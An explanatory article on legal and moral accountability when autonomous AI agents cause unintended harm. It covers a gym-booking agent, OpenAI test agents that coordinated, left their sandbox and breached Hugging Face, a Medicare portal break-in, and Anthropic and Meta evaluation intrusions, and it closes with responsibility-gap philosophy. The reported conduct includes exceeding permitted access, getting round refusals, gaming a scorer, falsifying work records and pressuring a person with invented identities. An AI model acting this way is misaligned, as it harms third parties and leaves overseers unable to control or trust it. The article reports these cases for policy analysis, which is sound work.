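# Who Is Accountable When Chains of AI Agents Cause Harm That No Human Intended

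## What does it mean for a chain of AI agents to cause harm that no one intended?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and networks. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent sends the email, moves the file or makes the booking itself. Companies and individuals now give agents long tasks with little supervision, and the agents sometimes cause damage that nobody asked for. Lawyers and philosophers find it hard to say who should answer for that damage, because both usually begin by looking for a person who did something wrong.

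In August 2026, ABC News reported a small Australian case that illustrates most of the difficulty. A man the press calls Andrew used an agent program named OpenClaw as a personal assistant. According to the fullest account, Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he first asked the agent to book his morning workouts. It found a way around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list.

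The gym's booking software takes instructions through an API, a set of commands that one program can send to another. This API did not properly check that the person cancelling a reservation was the one who held it. The agent tried cancelling the reservation of the customer at the head of the list, and it went through. "So, you've moved from #4 to #3 already," the agent reported. Andrew asked it to put the other customer back, and it said it could not.

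The story rests largely on what Andrew told ABC News, and many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. When Bonk (2026) covered the case in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, neither Anthropic, whose Claude model reportedly powered the agent, nor the developer of the booking software had responded. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, took the report seriously enough to publish advice the next day, but it relied on the ABC's account. The harm was also slight. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the agent bumped somebody from the class itself, but Information Age and the Directorate both describe the loss of a place on the waiting list.

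The Directorate says the user "didn't explicitly approve" the method, which leaves open whether he approved it implicitly. A person moves from fourth to third on a waiting list either because somebody ahead drops out or because he overtakes somebody. Andrew asked for an advantage over other customers, but he did not ask for one of them to lose a place altogether. Harm that no one intended can be quite close to something that someone did want, and much of the legal argument is about how close.

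### The people around the agent

The developer is the company that trains and supplies the AI model. In this case it was reportedly Anthropic, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, the software that connects a model to websites, email and payment services. He told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse to behave like this. The deployer is the company or person that puts an agent to work, and the user is the person who gives it its task. Andrew was both, but in a business they are usually different parties, because the firm deploys the agent and an employee types the request.

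A hosting company may also be involved, renting out the computers on which the model runs. No report names one in the fitness-class case, but Axios counts the cloud provider among those who might share responsibility, along with the model maker, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user. The most obvious victim is the stranger on the waiting list. The booking-software company is another, since the agent got into its system, though the company had failed to secure it. Companies that suffer computer intrusions are often both victims and potentially at fault. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, a question-and-answer piece on liability, lists the breached company among both the possible defendants and the possible plaintiffs.

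Each of these parties can plausibly say that it meant no harm. Anthropic supplied a general-purpose model, Steinberger published a tool, Andrew wanted to exercise, and the software company wrote careless code. Andrew Kay, an engineer at the security company Illumio, told Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorisation the vulnerability. The stranger would have kept the place if any one of the three had been missing.

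Policy researchers call this the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that a victim struggles to prove that any one of them caused it. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, adds two complications. Agents delegate to other agents, which may have different developers and users, so the number of people linked to the harm grows quickly. Companies at the end of the supply chain also often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less power in contract negotiations.

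### How an agent chain forms

An agent chain is a series of actions by one or more agents in which each action prompts the next and no person plans the whole. It starts with a goal, usually a loose one that specifies the result but leaves the method open. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example "minimise downtime for this server".

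The agent then works in a loop. A language model takes in the goal and the available information and produces a next action. A tool, such as a web browser or a payment service, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which produces another action, and so on until the goal is met or something stops the run. In the fitness-class case, the loop began with Andrew's question. The agent checked what the booking system would accept, made a trial cancellation, and reported success. Andrew learned what it had done to the other customer only afterward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that a string of such online actions can lead to a cyberattack.

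In longer chains, some systems create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and those may pass work on to other agents. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock, a senior adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, describes one person's task spreading across thousands of sub-agents. Weinstock argues that by the end, no human can easily reconstruct who or what did which part.

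Running the task again may not help an investigator. The five countries' agencies say that agents can act differently on identical instructions, partly because models generate their output with an element of chance and partly because the surroundings change. Records may not help either, since they can be enormous, repetitive and loosely structured. The agencies give the example of several agents that together approve payments or update records, and make an error. One agent planned, another retrieved the information and another executed the payment, each within its own narrow remit. The company then struggles to find which component or design choice produced the error, and so to explain the outcome or assign responsibility for it.

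### Forbidden routes, interactions and spreading errors

An agent may pursue a permitted goal by forbidden means. Engineers call this specification gaming, where the system satisfies the literal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. The Directorate put the fitness-class case in the same category. The intrusion of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, also belongs there, though its scale was far larger. Farrar describes it as an attempt to cheat on a security test. In cases like these there is at least a human instruction to examine, and it is fair to ask why nobody set or enforced a limit on the means.

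Harm can also come from the interaction between agents when no single agent has done anything unusual. The agencies describe planning, retrieval and execution agents that keep revising the plan and handing one another vague subtasks until the message traffic strains the whole system. Each agent is passing on work, as its designers intended. If the agents belong to different companies, each company may have tested its own carefully without seeing how they all behave together. This pattern is the worst for victims because there may be no careless act to point to.

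Finally, an error can spread from one agent to the next. One agent produces a false statement, the next accepts it as true and acts on it, and a minor mistake becomes a major one. New York City's MyCity chatbot, an advice service for business owners, told them they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Farrar notes that the model generated these answers and nobody at City Hall wrote them. A business owner could read the chatbot's advice and decide not to follow it, but in a chain of agents the next reader is often another program, which goes straight to the next step.

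These patterns overlap in practice, and they exclude the many cases in which someone did intend harm, though that person may be difficult to trace. For example, a criminal may plant instructions on a web page that an agent will read, or an insider may ask a maintenance agent to delete security logs along with its normal work.

### Blame, compensation and punishment

Responsibility for harm can be moral, civil or criminal. Moral responsibility is about whether someone deserves blame or owes an apology, given what they knew and could control, and people can judge it without a court. Civil liability is a legal duty to put things right, usually by paying compensation, and the injured party has to bring the claim and prove it. Criminal liability leads to punishment. The state prosecutes, the standard of proof is much higher than in a civil case, and for most crimes the prosecutor must also prove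 mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness.

The three can give different answers about the same event. Andrew, who later had his agent email the software provider about the flaw, might feel that he owed the stranger an apology. A civil claim would probably fail, because tort law, which lets people seek compensation from others with whom they have no contract, typically requires material damage, and a waiting-list place is worth next to nothing. That low value would not necessarily rule out a criminal case, because computer misuse laws, which forbid entering or damaging computers without permission, concern the unauthorised access itself.

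Legislators can also deliberately separate blame from compensation, as the United Kingdom has done for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Interface explains, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, insurers pay the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the crash. A victim can therefore be paid before anyone settles who was to blame.

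### The ladder of fault

In civil and criminal law, lawyers grade fault by how closely a person's state of mind was connected to the harm. Each lower grade requires less of a connection, and the lowest requires no particular state of mind. The examples below are variations on the fitness-class case, and only the missing check in the booking software comes from the reported facts.

| Rung | Meaning | Example |
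|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person aims at the harm. | A user orders the agent to delete the customer at the head of the waiting list. |
| Knowledge | The person has another aim but is practically certain that the harm will follow. | The agent reports that it can move the user up only by cancelling a stranger's place, and the user, who just wants the class, tells it to go ahead. |
| Recklessness | The person goes ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk. | A user sees that the agent has broken one booking rule, realises that it may well break another at somebody's expense, and sends it to the waiting list anyway. |
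| Negligence | The person or company fails to take the care that a reasonable one would have taken. | The software company lets one customer cancel another's place because nobody there thought to add a check. |
| Strict liability | The person or company must answer for the harm even after taking all reasonable care. | A court orders the deployer to compensate the stranger, although the deployer had tested the agent, restricted its access and supervised its work. |

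For agents, the most important distinction is between recklessness and negligence, and the real case falls near the line between them. When Andrew made his second request, the agent had already got round the gym's booking limit. If a user in that position understands what the agent has done, the second request starts to look like recklessness, a risk knowingly taken. A user who assumes that the gym accepts early bookings is negligent at worst. Two users could therefore differ in culpability even if they typed the same words to the same agent and got the same result.

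Negligence depends heavily on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person could have expected this kind of harm. Abungu (2026) explains that courts use it because it would be unfair to hold people accountable for freak accidents that no one could have predicted. Abungu calls the question "vexing" when an autonomous agent is the direct cause. A developer can expect that some agent will someday misuse some flaw in some website, but have no way of predicting this agent, this gym and this customer. How broadly a judge describes "this kind of harm" may therefore decide the case. Independent Tribune's legal experts expect foreseeability to become easier to argue if intrusions by agents become more common.

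Strict liability appeals to victims because it avoids that argument. But courts usually keep it for abnormally dangerous activities, and booking a gym class is hard to fit into that category. Whether running an autonomous agent with open access to the internet belongs there is a much more serious dispute.

### Why nobody can sue the agent

The fitness-class agent found the flaw, tried the cancellation and reported the result, but it is not on the ladder because it lacks legal personality, the status that allows someone or something to hold rights and duties in law. In most countries, according to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, only a legal person can owe duties, be a defendant, pay damages or have an intent that counts in law. Human beings and companies have that status, but AI systems do not. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under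 the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, took the same view of English law in a draft statement covered in *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons.

An agent has no assets with which to compensate the stranger it harmed, and a fine or prison sentence has no effect on software. A legislature could in principle make AI a legal person, much as companies already are, but a company has assets and directors who must respond on its behalf.

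So any claim or charge has to be brought against a person or a company. That is difficult when the most incriminating words in the file were written by an AI, which cannot be a defendant. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" reads like an admission, but to use it against Andrew or Anthropic, a lawyer needs a rule of attribution, which counts one actor's conduct or state of mind as another's. Several American law firms have advised clients that no court has yet decided whose intent counts when an AI program, rather than a human, causes an intrusion.

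A new California law, Assembly Bill 316, bars defendants that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself. They can still argue that their own conduct did not lead to the injury, or that someone else in the chain should share liability.

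## What happened in the known cases, and which human decisions led to them?

Nobody can sue the agent, so a lawyer has to ask what the people around it decided and what they knew at the time. Companies usually keep that information private, but in the second half of 2026 several AI developers published accounts of tests in which their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion is detailed enough to follow events almost day by day.

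### Hugging Face, May to July

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets, and OpenAI is one of its customers. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it ran the benchmark in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no open connection to the outside world. It also switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to persist with hard tasks and collaborate with other agents, and had never meant to release. The prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so the usual argument about which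 of them is accountable hardly arises.

The trouble began two months earlier, in training. The agents were supposed to download software packages from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network, instead of from the internet. OpenAI had unintentionally given them some tasks that required files they had no permitted way to get. On 12 May one agent left a note in the store asking others for a missing file. The next day other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI mentions no response.

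On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the store. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store, which went down late on 4 July.

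When responders investigated the outage on 5 July, they found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and spent that day and the next blocking the routes they knew about. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations.

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private source repository, but none of the changed code reached a release. In the process, they used an account belonging to a customer of an unnamed storage company, and an application that a customer of the cloud company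 Modal had left open to the public.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day OpenAI, a customer, got in touch to find out whether the attackers had reached its data. On 19 July an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's systems started a separate investigation. On 20 July responders found that files the agents had stored contained the same credentials that Hugging Face had found stolen. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and went public on 21 July.

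The restart of 7 July may matter more than the advice of 27 June not to stop the run, although that advice is the easiest decision to criticise. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were talking to one another and moving through the network, but apparently not that the agents had administrator control. By 7 July the company knew that an internal server had been fully compromised during a test, and it resumed the same kind of test after two days of repairs. In OpenAI's favour, the repairs closed the known routes, and the agents had to find a different one. OpenAI also says that its incident-response leaders were not aware of the message board, or of what the communication between agents meant. But the responders of 27 June had seen the board. Criminal law has to settle whether a company knows something that only its on-call staff know.

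Some causes predate both decisions. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. When OpenAI checked after the incident, it found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Training had also encouraged the behaviour. Rewarding a model for success during training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did, and OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by going outside the tools they were supposed to use. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the prototype. The prototype had also been training while the message board and the accidental internet access existed, so what the internal team saw signs of in May was probably part of how the agents learned to behave as they did in July.

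OpenAI also tested what would have happened with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI presents this result to reassure customers, and it is somewhat reassuring. But it also suggests that a simple precaution might have prevented much of the harm, and that OpenAI left it out.

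### What the outside investigators could check

Almost everything above about OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI itself. It says that CrowdStrike, a security firm, validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

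They found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some joined even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

The agents also organised themselves. One acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. This is an agent chain in the strict sense, since OpenAI had given each agent a separate task and meant to isolate them from one another.

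OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to cheat with, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had reached those answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI never built that check. If so, hundreds of agents attacked another company to get round a check that did not exist. A person reviewing the test beforehand could perhaps have predicted that agents would cheat, but hardly that they would attack this company for this reason.

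Agents also tried to falsify records of their own work. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Future investigators will need to know which copy of a log they have.

METR acknowledges the inquiry's narrow limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid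 discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, although it stands by its conclusions.

More important for questions of blame, METR's review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. There is therefore fairly good outside evidence about the agents, but very little about who at OpenAI saw what in May and June, or why the staff on call thought it safe to let the run continue.

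### The Medicare portal

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something. But in June, an agent broke into an Australian government website after OpenAI had asked it only to research medical spending.

The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that gives researchers aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026), the agent first used the portal normally, was refused certain information, and then found a way past the refusals. It accessed both public and non-public files, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

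The break-in took place on 18 June (19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs that the company began after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, read the message on 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

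84 days passed between the break-in and the notice. For the first 55 or so, nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the break-in. For at least the last 29, its security team knew but the Australian government did not. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's explanation that it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay was a human decision in a way that the break-in was not, and Albanese directed much of his criticism at the delay.

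The tabled documents also cast doubt on part of an early reassurance. In September Marles said that the agent's contact with three other official websites appeared "entirely normal" and that it had accessed only public information there. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal. Marles was right that the agent obtained only public information from the institute, but its attempt to get more was not normal.

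### Tests that reached the open internet

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three intrusions into real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

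All three intrusions happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it set no limits on where the model could look. But the internet was open, because Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

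Anthropic lists precautions that it or Irregular could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests. It also thinks a prompt specifying which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. These are ordinary omissions, and no technical training is needed to see what a more careful company would have done.

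In July Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developer wants, but it later changed its mind. In a longer assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also described the Opus 4.7 case, in which the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, in more serious terms.

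For the assessment, researchers also tested the claim that the models had simply believed the prompt. They restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and added stronger hints that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop was also partly luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and to "recklessness", its term for a model's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The term does not have its legal meaning here.

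The change of explanation also affects which human decisions were at fault. If a false prompt had misled a well-behaved model, the fault would lie with whoever wrote the prompt and left the connection open. If the model would have attacked even with fairly strong evidence that its targets were real, its training and pre-release testing were also at fault. Anthropic concedes that the testing gave no warning of a problem this severe.

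Meta disclosed a similar intrusion on 5 August. In a statement reported in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the contractor that Anthropic had also used. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. The technology news outlet The Information reported that the model had also altered that company's internal systems. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026), Meta had neither confirmed the alteration nor published a full report as of August.

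Irregular accepts part of the blame. In a statement reported by CyberScoop, it said it had "unintentionally" given models from Anthropic and OpenAI access to the internet. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario, though the two companies may mean different things by "scenario". Among Irregular's customers, Meta named its contractor in its first statement, while Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone. Neither response settles how the law would divide a loss between a laboratory and its contractor.

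In the same week, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in its cyber testing. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that it had intentionally allowed internet access and disabled the model providers' safeguards, as was its standard practice in such tests. One agent then invented online identities to pressure a real person to approve malicious code. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (ComplexDiscovery, also published by EDRM) counts 19 unsanctioned actions and notes that the institute found no resulting harm. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Of all the organisations here, it took the most openly calculated risk and seems to have contained the result fastest.

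### Later disclosures and a controlled experiment

OpenAI kept finding cases as it reviewed its past runs. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Many therefore happened before the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI had not yet started looking for them.

Disclosed incidents are limited as evidence because the companies chose what to look for and wrote the accounts while facing possible legal action. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, reports an experiment that avoids this problem because the researchers could watch what happened. They set up agents on OpenClaw, the same software Andrew used in the fitness-class case, and gave them lasting memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage and the ability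 to run commands on a computer. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others trying to cause trouble.

The researchers described eleven case studies. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without limit. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A deployer who supervises an agent mainly by reading its reports could miss such failures.

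The study was exploratory and does not show how often such failures happen in normal use. In some of its cases, a person was trying to make the agent misbehave, so the law would have somebody to blame. The study matters for questions of responsibility because the failures appeared under everyday conditions, with email and chat, and nobody had switched off safeguards for a hacking test. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that their incidents happened in test conditions that ordinary customers never encounter. The study makes that less reassuring, though the harm it recorded stayed within a laboratory set-up.

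### The cases compared

| Case | Task given | Human choices that made the harm possible | Warning signs | Damage | Legal aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Exploit weak software in a benchmark | OpenAI disabled safeguards, used a benchmark with apparently impossible tasks, let a run continue after an alert and restarted tests after an outage | Agents' messages in May, the alert of 27 June, the outage of 4 July | Agents ran code on 41 production workers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face did not sue; 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve records; Alabama issued a subpoena |
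| Medicare portal, June | Research medical spending | OpenAI ran an agent online without the usual safeguards, and waited at least 29 days to give notice | The portal's refusals, which nobody at OpenAI noticed at the time | The agent read non-public files; OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records | Australia set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation |
| Anthropic tests, from January | Retrieve hidden text from a fictional company | Anthropic set no limits on scope; Irregular's environment left the internet open; neither company checked | Signs in the transcripts that the targets were real | Models took credentials and user data, deleted records and spread malicious software to 15 systems | No known proceedings; METR agreed to investigate |
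| Meta test, disclosed in August | Complete a cybersecurity test | Irregular's environment left the internet open | None disclosed | The model broke into one unnamed company's service | No known proceedings; Meta promised a report |

Most of these cases came to light because Hugging Face noticed it was under attack and announced it. OpenAI matched its stray agents to that announcement, and its wider review then found the Medicare break-in. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its incidents. If Hugging Face's security staff had been less alert, several of the other victims might still not know. There were probably more cases than those published, and the table does not include companies that never search their logs.

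The legal response so far has come mostly from governments. Knowles (2026) reported in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* that Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had joined other states in a letter demanding that OpenAI preserve its records. According to Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026), the letter, dated 3 August, also asked OpenAI to stop testing advanced hacking abilities until it could show that it controlled such work responsibly.

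On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office went further and announced an investigation in a press release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state issued a subpoena, which compels a company to hand over evidence, and is examining whether the failures broke state consumer-protection laws, including the Alabama Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Such laws mainly concern how a business treats its customers and what it tells them, but Hugging Face was a third party to OpenAI's test. Marshall has not found that OpenAI broke the law. The subpoena could produce evidence that METR was not allowed to examine, including any record of why the run continued after 27 June.

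The Australian Signals Directorate is helping with the forensic investigation, and the taskforce is reviewing how the government handles cyber incidents that involve AI. Whether the agent's entry was a crime depends on computer misuse law. The government also sees the case as another reason for the AI safety legislation it wants to introduce in 2027. Members of parliament are likely to cite the 29 days of silence when they debate how quickly a company must report.

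## Can anyone be morally responsible for harm that no one meant or foresaw?

It is easier to blame people at OpenAI for their silence about the Medicare break-in than for the break-in itself, because the agent picked the method. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone deserves blame for harm of this kind. Their early examples were lifts, robot pets and weapons, but most of the arguments also apply to agent chains.

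### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the common view that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose between courses of action. Matthias argues that with an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control. The maker states what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

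Learning machines upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Nor could the maker have prevented every such error, since learning by trial and error requires making some. Matthias adds that software agents work out of their maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault only much later. He thinks society cannot do without such machines and must therefore deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

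Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the argument to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled their surrender. The aircraft does this for a reason, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no pilot.

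The programmers are responsible if they were careless, but they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway accepts the risk. And the more autonomous the weapon is, the more it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, since officers are held responsible for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it unfair to punish the officer for a choice that the officer did not control. Punishing the machine would require making it suffer, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever suffer in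 a way that has a moral claim on us.

Sparrow's closest parallel to autonomous weapons is child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to deserve punishment themselves. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

Put together and extended to AI agents, the argument runs like this:

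1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if that person had enough control over what caused it and knew enough about it.
2. An AI agent can cause harm through acts that its developer, deployer and user could neither control nor predict.
3. So no human being deserves blame for those acts.
4. The agent does not deserve blame either, because it is not the kind of thing that anyone can meaningfully punish.
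5. So some harms leave nobody to blame.
6. Such harms call for somebody to blame, so the lack of anyone is a moral problem.

### An agent chain that came with a warning

Suppose a developer releases a model and warns in its safety test report that agents sometimes looked for another way in after a system denied them access. A medical wholesaler uses the model to run a team of agents that track deliveries, and an employee asks them why a shipment is late. One agent asks another for the haulage company's records, but the company's system denies access. A third agent finds an unprotected page and alters a booking there to get the data. As a result, a refrigerated lorry goes to the wrong depot, and a clinic's vaccines spoil.

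Nobody wanted this or could have predicted the exact sequence of events, but the developer had described the behaviour that caused it. The example is plausible, since anyone who deploys agents today can read OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures from the summer of 2026.

Matthias allows that a lift maker might be responsible for failing to warn of the dangers in the manual, which suggests that a maker who does warn of them has a defence. He also holds that the programmer of a system that diagnoses lung cancer is not responsible for its false alarms if everyone knows its limitations beforehand, because society as a whole has chosen to accept the risk. Yet he thinks statistics cannot settle who is responsible, since knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will not fail.

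The argument is weak here because people are usually blamed for taking a risk if they knew the general danger, even if they could not foresee the particular harm. Drunk drivers are blameworthy because they know that driving drunk is dangerous, even though they don't know whom they will hit or whether they will hit anyone. Similarly, the wholesaler did not need to foresee the lorry and the vaccines. It needed to know that its agents might go around a refusal, and the developer had told it so. Premise 2 is therefore true of the particular act but false of the kind of act, and premise 1 sounds plausible only if "knew enough" does not mean knowing every detail.

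Sparrow's reasoning also implies that the wholesaler is responsible. He says that when a limitation is disclosed, responsibility passes to whoever deploys the system anyway. He excuses the deployer only when the machine has a kind of autonomy that goes beyond unpredictability, and he admits that the nature of this autonomy "must remain somewhat mysterious". We can easily show that today's agents are unpredictable, but until someone can say what further autonomy they have, the comparison with artillery holds.

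The developer may still be responsible, because its report proves that it knew about the behaviour and released the model anyway. How much that matters depends on whether the developer could have reduced the problem and whether a buyer could act on the warning, for example by cutting off the agents' access to outside systems.

### Blame for an earlier choice

Many philosophers accept premise 2 but reject premise 3. They trace blame back to an earlier moment when someone had control. Drunk drivers may be unable to steer by the time they crash, but they could have declined the drinks. Nobody at OpenAI directed the agents into Hugging Face either, but people there chose to switch off the safeguards and restart the tests.

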